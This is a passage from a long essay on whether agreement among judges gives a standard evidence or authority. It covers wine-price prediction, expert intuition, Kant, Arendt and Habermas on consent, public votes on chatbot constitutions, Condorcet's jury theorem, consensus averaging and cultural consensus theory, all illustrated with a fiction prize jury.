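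log of price = constant + 0.0238 × age + 0.616 × temperature − 0.00386 × harvest rain + 0.00117 × winter rain

Age is in years, and temperature is the average in degrees Celsius from April to September. Harvest rain is the rainfall in August and September, and winter rain is the rainfall from October to March before the growing season, both in millimetres. Because the equation predicts the logarithm of the price, a given change in any of these changes the price by a fixed percentage. One extra degree raises it by about 85 per cent, and an extra 100 millimetres of harvest rain lowers it by about 32 per cent. An extra 100 millimetres of winter rain raises it by about 12 per cent, and each year of age by about 2 per cent. So a vintage that was one degree warmer than another of the same age, with 100 millimetres less harvest rain, should sell for about 2.7 times as much. The equation accounts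 for 83 per cent of the variation in price between vintages, while age alone accounts for 21 per cent.

In 1991 Ashenfelter predicted that the 1989 and 1990 vintages would be outstanding. Many wine writers disagreed, but he reports that nearly everyone later agreed with him. Market prices also seemed slow to reflect weather that was already known. Based on its weather, the 1967 vintage should have sold for about half the price of a group of good vintages from the 1960s. It sold for about three-quarters of their price in 1972 and the predicted half by 1979. By 1989 it had fallen to about a quarter, which the equation did not predict.

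### When the outcome is another opinion

The main objection is that an auction price is a record of people's verdicts. Ashenfelter writes that wine prices record the quality of the grapes, but he doesn't always treat them that way. He calls the 1973 vintage somewhat above average and says it has always been cheap, so he has bought and drunk a lot of it. He calls 1989 and 1990 superior to 1982, although the 1982s cost two or three times as much, and suggests that people buy the 1982s as status symbols. In these cases he trusts the weather or his own palate over the price. He may well be right, but then price can't be what makes one wine better than another.

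One can see his equation as a version of Goldberg's model in which the market is the judge. It keeps buyers' usual habit of paying more for wine from hot, dry summers and drops their passing enthusiasms. It would also keep any mistake that buyers always make. If they had always overvalued rich wines and undervalued light ones, the equation would too, and more years of prices wouldn't reveal the mistake.

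The equation shows that mature prices closely follow the rainfall of thirty years earlier. That would be surprising if those prices only reflected fashion, especially since early buyers seem to have ignored the weather. The most likely explanation is that the weather changed the wine and drinkers noticed. But as with the key in Hume's barrel, finding the cause of a difference doesn't show which wine is better.

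Prices may not reflect what buyers think of quality. In *Artificial Aesthetics* (Karim, 2026), 117 people rated pieces of text written by four AI models and then bid up to $15 for access to the model they preferred. Their ratings of the prose's quality and originality had no statistically significant relation to their bids. The bids were hypothetical, so this is weak evidence about real markets, but it gives the prize office a reason not to assume that readers thought its best-selling pamphlet was the best written.

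Dawes's criterion at Oregon has the same weakness as Ashenfelter's, because it consists of professors' opinions of their students. Dawes defends it by arguing that these opinions largely determine what jobs the students get. This makes the opinions worth predicting, but they could still be wrong.

He also argues that a formula can help when no outcome is available. An admissions committee can't measure what he calls "professional self-actualization", but it can be fairly sure that intelligence and past achievement contribute to it, so it can add up applicants' scores for those. He describes a dispute in Denver over which bullets the police should carry. Researchers asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve and asked ballistics experts to rate the available bullets on each point. The policymakers couldn't agree on how much weight to give each point, so the researchers weighted them equally.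 Using the formula, they found a bullet that was more likely to stop an attacker than the old one and less likely to injure people, and the city council accepted it.

This worked because everyone in Denver agreed about which way each feature counted. Nobody, for example, wanted more injured bystanders. Jurors often disagree about whether a feature counts for or against a story. The newcomer first counted the wedding story's ornate descriptions against it, then in its favour after her colleague's lesson. A formula would apply either view consistently but couldn't show which was right.

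Where there is no independent criterion, a fitted rule predicts opinion, which can be useful to a publisher, for example. Goldberg's results suggest that the rule may be more accurate than the opinions it came from, if those opinions can be right or wrong. But he could show this only because he had the actual diagnoses to compare them with. With stories, the office would have to assume that the jurors' policy was sound and that their departures from it were mostly noise. A reader who thinks the best judgements break the usual pattern would assume the opposite, and the archive couldn't show which assumption was correct.

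### When to trust intuition

Some experts judge very well without any formula. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to work out which ones. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement and Klein had spent his studying experts who decide well under pressure, so they expected to disagree, but they mostly agreed.

Klein's best-known subjects, commanders of firefighting crews, seldom compare options. They recognise the kind of fire they are facing, think of one plan, imagine how it would go, and change it only if they foresee a problem. The paper also describes nurses who could tell that a premature baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but who couldn't at first explain how. When researchers questioned them about particular cases, the nurses identified signs that had not yet appeared in the medical literature,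 including a few that were the opposite of the signs in adults. Because the blood tests confirmed the nurses' judgements, they can be said to have had tacit knowledge of the kind Polanyi described.

Kahneman's formative experience came as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, when he interviewed candidates for officer training and felt that he understood each of them. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He called this the illusion of validity.

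Kahneman and Klein conclude that an expert's intuition deserves trust only when the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and the expert has had a chance to learn them. In practice, learning them means finding out promptly and often whether earlier judgements were right. The expert's confidence is a poor guide. Larrick and Feiler write in *Expertise in Decision Making* that researchers from both camps now agree that expertise develops only under specifiable conditions.

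Few people who judge value for a living meet both conditions. A comedian does, at least when judging what will make an audience laugh, because the audience responds within seconds. A cook who sees what diners leave on their plates quickly learns what they like, and an auctioneer who estimates prices learns the sale prices the same afternoon. But in each case the feedback is about other people's responses, so a comedian who wanted to know whether a joke was too easy would learn little from the laughter.

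Literary editors would find it harder to fit a standard to data, because sales figures take a year or more to arrive and editors rarely learn what became of the books they turned down. People who award research grants may wait ten years for results, and the grant itself helps the project succeed. Dawes makes a similar point about admissions officers, who take credit for a student's success even when the teaching produced it. Models that predict citations can shorten the wait, but citations are also other people's responses to the work.

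Hume could say that criticism has a criterion, which is whether a work lasts for generations. But critics are dead long before that result is known, so they can't learn from it the way a nurse learns from blood tests.

The only prompt feedback that a prize juror gets comes from the other jurors. If she praises a story and they wince, she learns that they disagree, and after ten seasons she may be able to predict their reactions very accurately. To her, this could easily feel like good judgement. Klein's colleagues often identify experts by asking their peers, but Kahneman and Klein add that there must be evidence that the peers' consensus reflects real success. For firefighters, that evidence can be how much of a building they saved.

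The prize office could give its jurors something comparable by asking them to predict how many of its outside readers will finish each story. The jurors would have the answers within weeks, and those with any talent for prediction would probably improve. They would still have to decide how much a story's completion rate matters, because a juror may reasonably believe that an excellent story will lose half its readers by the third page.

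## Consent as the source of a standard's authority

Completion figures can't show how much a completion rate should count. The prize office could ask the entrants, jurors and readers to agree on a weight. On one view of authority, their agreement would make the weight binding even if a better one existed. Philosophers who hold such views disagree about whether people must actually agree, or whether it is enough that they would agree after a fair discussion.

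### Kant's demand for everyone's assent

Kant wouldn't let other people's praise decide his young poet's judgement, yet he thought that anyone who calls a thing beautiful asks everyone to agree. In sections 20 to 22 of the *Critique of Judgement*, he tries to explain what entitles a person to ask this. They can't prove their verdict from a rule, because it rests on a feeling. Kant says they must be relying on a principle that works through feeling and still holds for everyone, which he calls a common sense. He distinguishes it from ordinary good sense, which works with concepts, even if only vague ones.

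Kant's argument for a common sense starts from knowledge. To know an object, a person has to gather what the senses supply, using her imagination, and unify it, using her understanding. For each object, some balance between imagination and understanding suits knowledge best, and only feeling can detect that balance. Unless the sceptics are right, people can share what they know, so Kant infers that they must also be able to share this state of mind and the feeling that goes with it. The last step is the weakest. If two jurors can both follow the ferry story, their minds presumably work in similar ways, but it doesn't follow that the story will please them both.

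Kant says that everyone ought to agree, not that they will, so a survey of readers could neither establish nor refute the claim. He calls the common sense an "ideal norm" and leaves open whether people have it by nature or have yet to acquire it.

In section 40 of the *Critique of Judgment*, Kant describes how to judge by a sense common to all. The judge compares her verdict with the possible judgements of other people, not their actual ones, by setting aside whatever is peculiar to her own situation. A juror who grew up beside a ferry might ask whether the story would move her if she hadn't. Kant also tells people to think for themselves, so the juror imagines other standpoints without adopting anyone's opinion. Nobody has consented to anything in this procedure. Kant does remark that people expect one another to care about sharing their pleasures, as if from "an original compact dictated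 by humanity itself". But he treats this as a fact about sociable people, which has no bearing on what justifies a judgement of taste.

### Visiting other standpoints

The political theorist Hannah Arendt read Kant's account of taste as a model for politics. According to *We feel our freedom* (Zerilli, 2005), she thought that people making political judgements also seek general agreement without deducing anything from a rule. Arendt described forming an opinion by imagining the standpoints of people who were absent. She distinguished this from empathy and from "counting noses and joining a majority", because she kept thinking as herself while imagining herself in positions other than her own. The abstract of *Arendt in crisis* adds that for Arendt this matters most when people have lost the prejudices they used to share. By seeking one another's possible agreement, they confirm that they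 still have some common ground.

Iris Marion Young objected that people can take account of other perspectives because they have heard them, not imagined them. She thought Arendt's method treats social positions as interchangeable and so ignores differences of power. The jurors who found the fishermen's dialogue slack could easily have imagined a dialect speaker who agreed with them.

Linda Zerilli replies that Arendt never dismissed real dialogue, and that imagination is more than a substitute for it. Her example is the 1848 Declaration of Sentiments, in which women's rights advocates at Seneca Falls declared that men and women are created equal. The existing concept of political equality had developed around white men with property, so Zerilli thinks the signers couldn't simply apply it to women. They had to imagine a relation between equality and the sexes that most people didn't yet see.

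This explains well how a new standard can arise, but not why the standard should bind someone who rejects it. Arendt may not have meant to explain that. She wrote that the judgement of a spectator, such as Kant's enthusiasm for the French Revolution, "does not tell one how to act".

### Habermas's discourse principle

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) complained that Arendt had left a "yawning abyss" between knowledge and opinion, and he wanted arguments to bridge it. In *Communicative Ethics*, Habermas (1998) says that Kant expected each person, alone, to imagine everyone else's situation, which is plausible only if people live in fairly similar ways. When they don't, he says, they have to test a norm together, each from their own understanding of themselves and the world.

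Under Habermas's discourse principle, a norm can claim validity only if everyone concerned could accept it in a practical discussion. A second principle requires that they could jointly accept, without coercion, the foreseeable consequences for each person's interests and values if everybody follows the norm. By acceptance Habermas means agreement for reasons that bear on whether the norm deserves recognition. He contrasts this with a contract, which each party may sign for his own advantage.

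But if people accept a norm because there are good reasons for it, its authority might seem to come from those reasons alone, with acceptance serving only as evidence of them. Habermas agrees that agreement about facts is only evidence of the truth, but he thinks agreement helps to make norms valid because they belong to a social world that people make. This is easier to believe about the closing date for entries than about a norm against cruelty, since the victim's pain seems to matter whatever anyone has agreed.

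The word "could" causes a separate difficulty, because an entrant who would have accepted the rules after an ideal discussion hasn't accepted them. If the office tells her that she would have, it is asking her to trust its prediction of how a discussion that never took place would have ended.

Even if the discourse principle is sound, it probably can't settle which story is better. Habermas thinks everyone could agree on questions of justice, but he expects people in modern societies to go on disagreeing about what makes a life good. Questions of literary merit look more like the second kind. His principle could support a rule that no juror may judge her sister's entry, but it gives jurors little help in judging the ferry story.

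### A rule that nobody thinks best

Suppose the five jurors mark dialogue, structure and ending separately and must decide how to weight the marks. Two want the ending to count for half, two want dialogue to, and one wants structure to. Each juror prefers equal weights to either of the other two proposals, so they adopt equal weights unanimously.

Anyone who took this vote as evidence would conclude that equal weights are probably best, although all five jurors think they are not. The vote works much better as a source of authority. If the wedding story wins under equal weights, a juror who preferred the ferry story can't fairly complain, because she accepted the rule.

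Habermas would ask why the jurors accepted it. If each was only avoiding something worse, they made a bargain. If they all thought that no juror's favourite should prevail over the others', they shared a reason, but it was about fairness between jurors, not good writing.

Agreement used as evidence calls for a different procedure from agreement used as consent. Five matching verdicts are better evidence if the jurors read alone, but a rule has a better claim to bind the jurors if they heard one another's objections before accepting it. Their acceptance does not bind the entrants, who sign a separate form and can only stay out if they dislike its terms.

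### A public vote on a chatbot's rules

Developers of chatbots face a similar problem on a larger scale, because one set of rules governs replies to people who agree about very little. In a method called Constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, and a language model uses them to compare pairs of possible replies. The developers then train the chatbot on these comparisons. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, originally wrote its own list. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, to get one from the public.

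For the experiment described in *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population in age, gender, income and region. The participants proposed rules and voted on one another's proposals through an online platform called Polis. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and rules that training couldn't implement.

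The platform sorted the participants by their votes into two opinion groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. The researchers ranked the statements by "group-aware consensus", which is the estimated share of the first group that agrees with a statement multiplied by the share of the second. They worked down the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, which a statement reaches if about 85 per cent of each group supports it. The invented figures below show how the measure works when one group is twice the size of the other.

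| Statement | Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | Everyone | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 50% | 80% | 0.48 |
| B | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.56 |
| C | 60% | 95% | 72% | 0.57 |
| D | 90% | 85% | 88% | 0.77 |

An ordinary vote would rank A second, but group-aware consensus puts it last because half the smaller group doesn't support it. The smaller group can therefore keep out rules it dislikes. It has much less power to get a rule it wants, since C also falls below the cut-off even though nearly everyone in that group supports it.

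*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. This is a little unfair, since the measure was designed to prevent majority rule, but it is true for any minority that the sorting fails to detect. If thirty participants shared an unusual need and were spread evenly across both groups, their votes would change each group's figure by about three percentage points. Such people depend on the sympathy of others, which they sometimes get. For example, the public's constitution includes a principle that replies should be accessible to people with disabilities, which Anthropic's did not.

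The measure also excludes statements that divide the two groups. One rejected statement put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither had enough support in both groups, so the public's constitution doesn't rank these values. The researchers didn't ask participants how to weigh principles against each other, and left that to the model.

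Huang and colleagues trained two models that were identical except that one used the public's constitution and the other used Anthropic's. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. But its answers to a survey of political opinions were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans in every part of the political spectrum. The researchers think this was because it more often declined to give an opinion, having learned from principles that favour impartiality. People may well want a chatbot to be more reticent than they are, so the result doesn't show that the process failed.

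It is less clear whether the participants got what they voted for. They saw no examples of how a model would behave under their rules, and the researchers had no direct measure of whether the model followed those rules. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely models trained this way follow a particular principle. The researchers had also screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, after a trial without the screening produced poor data. The screening made the votes better informed but excluded people whom chatbots may still affect.

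### Asking which value is wiser

People easily agree to vague rules. One principle in the public's constitution is that the model should choose the reply with "the most good qualities", which hardly anyone could oppose. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) cites this principle as a typical failure of votes on principles and proposes a different method.

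Researchers used a chatbot based on GPT-4 to interview 500 Americans about how an AI system should answer one of three difficult questions. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what to do. The chatbot asked participants what they had focused on when making similar choices, and turned their answers into "values cards". One card favors replies that help the girl find people in her life with more wisdom and experience. Participants then read short stories, written by GPT-4, in which someone moves from one value to another, and judged whether that person had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow between the two values. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows.

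Each participant later saw their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one they had judged less wise, and 89 per cent thought their value had been placed fairly. This is impressive for a subject like abortion, but they were approving only a small part of the graph, and nobody had yet seen how a model trained on it would behave.

The method also mixes the two kinds of consent. A participant who says that one value is wiser than another is giving a verdict, not accepting a rule. To bring out expertise, the researchers combined these verdicts using PageRank, a formula developed for ranking web pages, which gives a value more weight if it is judged wiser than values that themselves rank highly. Women who had considered an abortion most often expressed a value called "Informed Autonomy". As more participants' judgements came in, this value rose towards the top under PageRank but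 slipped slightly in a simple vote count. Hume might have approved of giving experienced judges more influence, but a participant who cares about having an equal say might not.

The chatbot steered participants who began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder" towards a more personal value, on which agreement is easier. Someone who believes that abortion is murder might think the card had left out the main point. Klingefjord and colleagues found no sign of this, since participants with ideological opening messages were as likely as others to say that their values expressed what they cared about. But the system that interviewed them also wrote stories designed to make each change of value look like a gain in wisdom. The researchers acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people and that they don't know by how much.

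### Common statements and public surveys

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a system built by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind, and reports experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several statements for the whole group, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to pick a statement, then revised it after the members criticised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and their views tended to move closer together.

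The name "Habermas Machine" overstates the system's likeness to Habermas's ideal. He wanted people to answer one another's reasons, but these participants communicated only through the machine, which its designers had trained to produce statements that people would endorse. A group can endorse a statement because it resolves their disagreement or because its wording hides the disagreement. The written criticisms give some protection against the second case, since a member can object that the draft has dropped her point.

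More recently, OpenAI has asked the public about rules it had already written in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. In February 2025 OpenAI reported pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour and proposed rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, describes a survey of over 1,000 people worldwide on how its models should behave. OpenAI found that their views largely agreed with the Spec, and changed the Spec in response to some of the disagreements. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news report, reports 80 per cent agreement and says the participants were originally from more than 50 countries.

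This is a much wider range of people than either American experiment reached, though a thousand people can include only a handful from most countries. OpenAI consulted them but didn't need their consent. According to a summary on the Longterm Wiki, the company turned the disagreements into proposals, adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. It may have had good reasons each time, but the participants couldn't overrule it. If 80 per cent agreement gives the Spec any authority, it is hard to see how that authority extends to the other 20 per cent.

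### Standards for a role

All these projects look for rules that suit the public in general. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that this is the wrong target if it means adding up everyone's preferences. Preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values, and some values can't be added together because they share no common scale. The paper proposes that an AI system should meet standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the role should negotiate and agree to those standards.

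People already set standards for human roles by agreement. A friend may praise a writer's story out of kindness, and a publisher may reject it because it won't sell, but a juror for a fiction prize should do neither. Entrants, jurors and readers can agree on this without sharing a taste in fiction. They might also agree that a juror must finish every story and must say when her vote relies on a colleague's account.

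People with very different values can reach agreement by negotiating, because each needs only a sufficient reason to accept the terms. But negotiation also favours whoever can most easily walk away. A prize office with four hundred entrants can do without any one of them, and a company can release a chatbot before the negotiations finish. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want terms that people could accept as fair, which excludes some bargains, but somebody then has to judge which terms are fair. Even once the terms of a juror's role are agreed, she still has to decide whether the ferry story is better than the wedding story.

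### When persuasion produces consent

People often accept a standard because somebody persuaded them to. Habermas distinguishes two kinds of persuasion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*. In communicative action, a speaker seeks agreement by making claims that she is ready to support with reasons and that the hearer is free to reject. In strategic action, she tries to influence him to get what she wants, sometimes while pretending to seek agreement. Critics reply that strategic speakers needn't be selfish, and most commentators think Habermas failed to prove that strategic speech depends on communicative speech. The distinction may still be useful, but it is hard for an observer to apply, because an advocate who is paid to win may use only true statements and good arguments.

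AI systems have made this a practical problem, because chatbot conversations can shift people's political opinions. An organisation that consulted the public through a persuasive chatbot might win consent to any of several standards. That consent would then reflect the organisation's influence more than the merits of the standard.

Open persuasion damages consent less than hidden persuasion does, because a person who knows she is hearing one side can ask for the other. If the reasons still convince her after she hears it, her change of mind may be what Habermas hoped discussion would produce.

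Before it claims the entrants' consent to a rule, the prize office could test whether their agreement depends on the order in which they hear the arguments. If it wants completion rates to count for a third of each story's score, it could have one chatbot argue for the rule and another against it, let each entrant talk to both in random order, and ask for a decision a month later. If most entrants side with whichever chatbot they heard last, the office has learned little about the rule. If most accept it in either order and can state the main objection to it, their acceptance counts for much more. Some entrants will probably still refuse after hearing both sides, and the office will have to decide whether the rule applies to their stories too.

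## When agreement is evidence

Entrants who accept every rule of the prize still don't know whether its jury can pick the better story. The strength of the jurors' agreement as evidence depends on how often each juror is right and how often they are wrong about the same stories.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the first precise result in 1785. He assumed that one of two options is correct, that every judge has the same better-than-even chance of choosing it, and that the judges' mistakes are independent. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right increases with the number of judges and approaches certainty.

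Suppose each judge is right 60 per cent of the time. With eleven judges, the majority is right if at least six of them are. There are 462 ways to choose six judges out of eleven, so the chance that exactly six are right is 462 × 0.6⁶ × 0.4⁵, or about 22 per cent. Adding the chances for seven to eleven gives about 75 per cent. A majority of five such judges would be right about 68 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. But if each judge is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of eleven is right about 25 per cent of the time, so a larger group is less reliable.

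A bigger jury can also do worse when some members are more accurate than others. If a juror who is right 90 per cent of the time joins two colleagues who are each right 60 per cent of the time, their majority is right only 79 per cent of the time. The jury would do better if her vote outweighed the other two combined, but the prize office would need to know which juror she is.

### Mistakes that judges share

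Independence is the hardest of Condorcet's assumptions to satisfy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) notes that votes can be correlated even if no voter influences another, because the same causes affect all the voters. Jurors who read in separate rooms may still have had the same teachers. If the ferry story opens like last year's winner, all five may overrate it.

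Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a formula from survey statistics to measure how much this matters:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The agreement of n judges carries as much weight as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges, where r is the average correlation between the errors of any two of them. The judges all count in full if r is 0 and count as a single judge if r is 1. With a correlation of 0.2, a hundred judges carry the weight of 100 / 20.8, or about five, independent judges.

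This is because each judge's error has a part that all the judges share and a part that is the judge's own. If the total variance of each judge's error is 1 and the correlation is 0.2, the shared part has a variance of 0.2 and the individual part 0.8. Averaging a hundred scores cuts the individual part to 0.008 but leaves the shared part at 0.2. The total, 0.208, is about what five independent judges would leave. However many judges are added, they are never equivalent to more than 1/r independent judges, where r is the correlation, and here that limit is five. The formula is exact for averages of equally accurate scores but only a guide for majority votes. Kohli found that nine AI models were equivalent to about two independent ones.

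The office can't easily apply the formula to its own jurors. The formula's r is a correlation between errors, and the office can't identify errors without knowing the right answers. The archive records only how often the jurors agreed, and good jurors agree often because they are often right.

Shared causes of error also limit how accurate even an enormous jury can be. Suppose the better story is fairly easy to recognise in 80 per cent of choices, and in these choices each juror picks it 70 per cent of the time. The other 20 per cent are misleading, perhaps because the weaker story has a fashionable subject, and each juror picks the better one only 30 per cent of the time. Within each kind of choice, the jurors' mistakes are independent.

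| | One juror right | Majority of five right | Majority of a huge jury right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier choices | 70% | 84% | nearly 100% |
| Misleading choices | 30% | 16% | nearly 0% |
| All choices | 62% | 70% | about 80% |

The larger jury is better overall, but it is almost always wrong about the misleading choices. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved more generally that a majority becomes more accurate as the jury grows, but only up to a limit set by how often the shared evidence points the right way. If a thousand jurors vote almost unanimously, individual mistakes are very unlikely to be the explanation, but something may have misled them all.

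Jurors who talk before voting become less independent, but they may become more accurate, as the newcomer did when her colleague pointed out the groom's absent brother. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that discussion usually improves judgement, though it can also spread misleading evidence. The office could collect scores before and after the meeting, which would at least show how many jurors had reached the verdict separately.

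Michael Morreau proved a similar theorem for grades in 2021. Suppose that a painting has a true grade and that judges grade it independently. The middle grade becomes more reliable as more judges are added, provided each judge would overrate the painting less than half the time and underrate it less than half the time. This condition is easy to meet for an average painting but hard to meet for a masterpiece, which judges can easily underrate but can hardly overrate.

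### Averaging until everyone agrees

Since the office doesn't know who its best juror is, it could let the jurors decide how far to trust one another. The statistician Morris DeGroot described a way to do this in 1974, and *Convergence to Consensus* (Lehrer and Wagner, 1981) developed a similar model into a theory of rational agreement. Each person divides a total weight of 1 among the group's members, including herself, according to how much she respects their judgement. She then replaces her opinion with the weighted average of everyone's opinions, and the group repeats this until the opinions stop changing.

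Suppose two jurors guess how many of a hundred outside readers will finish the ferry story. The first guesses 80, and weights her own guess 0.8 and her colleague's 0.2. The second guesses 50, and weights his own guess 0.6 and hers 0.4. After one round, her guess is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 50 = 74, and his is 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 50 = 62.

| Round | First juror | Second juror | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80 | 50 | 30 |
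| 1 | 74 | 62 | 12 |
| 2 | 71.6 | 66.8 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 70.6 | 68.7 | 1.9 |
| Limit | 70 | 70 | 0 |

Each round shrinks the gap between the jurors' estimates to two-fifths of its previous size, so their estimates converge on 70. If 45 readers then finish the story, both jurors will be further from the truth than the second juror was at the start. If 95 finish, the jurors will still have agreed on 70, because the calculation doesn't use the number of readers who actually finish.

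The first juror's guess counts for two-thirds of the final figure because the second juror gives her twice as much weight as she gives him. If she were more stubborn and gave him a weight of only 0.05, the consensus would move to about 77, even though she knew no more than before.

Keith Lehrer defended repeated averaging by arguing that refusing to average is dogmatic, because it in effect gives everyone else's opinion zero weight. Martini, Sprenger and Colyvan (2012), in *Resolving Disagreement Through Mutual Respect*, reply that someone could reasonably average once and then stop. In the second round, a juror learns only that her colleague has moved towards her, in response to an opinion she already held. If she moves again, she counts the same evidence twice.

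They also see no reason in the model to use an ordinary average. A weighted geometric average, which multiplies the guesses instead of adding them, would bring the same two jurors to agreement at about 68. Gilardoni and Clayton found in *On Reaching a Consensus* that a closely related way of pooling experts' probabilities reaches consensus under essentially the same conditions as the ordinary average. So reaching agreement doesn't show that a procedure is the right one.

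A more practical objection to the weights is that the jurors' respect for one another may be a poor way to find the best juror. Martini and colleagues cite research on expert judgement which found that the people others consider expert usually perform no better than the rest.

### Finding the best judges without an answer key

The office might learn more from its archive than from its jurors' opinions of each other. Anthropologists studying an unfamiliar culture face a similar problem, because they know neither the right answers nor which informants to believe. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) showed how to estimate both the answers and each informant's reliability from the pattern of agreement among informants. Their method, cultural consensus theory, is based on the idea that people who know a subject tend to agree with each other more than people who are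 guessing.

In their model, a person's competence is the probability that she knows the answer to a question. If she doesn't know, she guesses. Suppose two jurors answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether each story deserves a place on the shortlist. If both know the answer, they match. If at least one is guessing, they match half the time. The match rate is therefore the product of their competences plus half of whatever remains, which rearranges to:

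2 × match rate − 1 = first juror's competence × second juror's competence

One such equation can't separate the two competences, but three jurors supply three equations.

| Pair | Match rate | 2 × match rate − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| A and C | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| B and C | 0.74 | 0.48 |

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives the square of A's competence, 0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48 = 0.81. So A's competence is 0.9, B's is 0.72 / 0.9 = 0.8, and C's is 0.54 / 0.9 = 0.6. Counting lucky guesses, A is right 95 per cent of the time, B 90 per cent and C 80 per cent. The office can now weight their votes. If A says yes to a story while B and C say no, the odds are 36 to 19 in favour of no.

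Romney and colleagues tested the method on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. Competences estimated from agreement alone correlated at .93 with the students' actual scores, and the method recovered the right answer to 39 of the questions. It missed the question of whether the star of *Spartacus* had the surname Burton, because most of the students wrongly thought he did. Answers from only four students, two of whom scored rather poorly, were enough to recover 37.

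The method can also show that a group has no common standard. In Guatemala, Susan Weller asked townspeople which of 27 illnesses were contagious and which needed "hot" or "cold" remedies. The answers about contagion fitted the model well, because a single underlying factor explained most of the pattern of agreement. The answers about remedies didn't fit, and eleven of the 23 informants appeared to have negative competence, which the model doesn't allow. A simple vote on remedies would still have produced a majority for almost every illness, without showing that the townspeople lacked a common standard.

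### What this does for Hume

Cultural consensus theory has much the same circularity that critics found in Hume's account of good judges and good works, yet the students' results show that it can work. Two unknowns that depend on each other can both be solved for if there are enough equations. So Hume's circle need not be vicious, provided that the judges are responding to a common standard and their errors are independent of one another.

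The result depends heavily on both conditions. Suppose B and C discuss the entries, and their match rate rises from 0.74 to 0.80. The same calculation now gives competences of about 0.80 for A, 0.89 for B and 0.67 for C. B appears to be the best juror, though nobody's judgement has improved.

A bias that all the jurors share is worse, because it may not disturb the equations at all. Suppose A, B and C trained together and learned to recognise a house style with competences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The house style coincides with real merit for 70 per cent of stories, so the three are right about merit only 62 to 68 per cent of the time. Their match rates are still exactly those in the table, so the method gives them the same high competences as before.

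A fourth juror joins from elsewhere. She recognises merit itself with a competence of 0.9, so she is right 95 per cent of the time. But she matches the others on only 61 to 66 per cent of stories, so the equations put her competence at 0.36, the lowest on the jury. All the match rates still fit a single standard perfectly, so the office could not detect its mistake from the data.

If a second newcomer as good as the first joined, the two would match on about 90 per cent of stories, when the model predicts about 56 per cent. The office would then see that its jurors were not all applying the same standard, but it still couldn't tell from the match rates which standard was merit and which was the house style.

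Even the signs of the competence estimates rest on an assumption. A's competence squared is 0.81, so her competence could be 0.9 or −0.9. Three jurors who reliably chose the worse story would agree with one another as often as three who reliably chose the better one. Romney and colleagues rule this out by assuming that nobody's competence is negative. That assumption is reasonable for general knowledge, and probably for fiction too, but the jurors' agreement can't establish it.

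### Answers more popular than people expect

All these methods can fail when most people make the same mistake. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose a way to recover the right answer from a well-informed minority. They ask people for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then choose whichever answer is more popular than predicted.

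One experiment asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and how many others would agree with their answer. Most people said yes, because Philadelphia is a large and famous city in the state. Those who said no probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg, and also realised that many people don't know this. People who answered yes expected nearly everyone to agree with them, while people who answered no expected to be in the minority. The average prediction for yes was therefore higher than the actual vote for yes, which made the correct answer, no, "surprisingly popular".

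Asking people how confident they are wouldn't solve the problem, because those who were wrong about Philadelphia were about as confident as those who were right. Prelec and colleagues also prove that two questions with opposite answers can produce identical votes and identical levels of confidence, even from perfectly rational people. The predictions supply the information needed to tell such questions apart.

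Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the method made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than majority voting. It made 48 per cent fewer on state capitals but only 14 per cent fewer on general knowledge, where people mostly predicted an even split, so their predictions gave the method little information. According to PsyPost, Seung called the method "elitist" because it looks for experts and "democratic" because anyone might be one.

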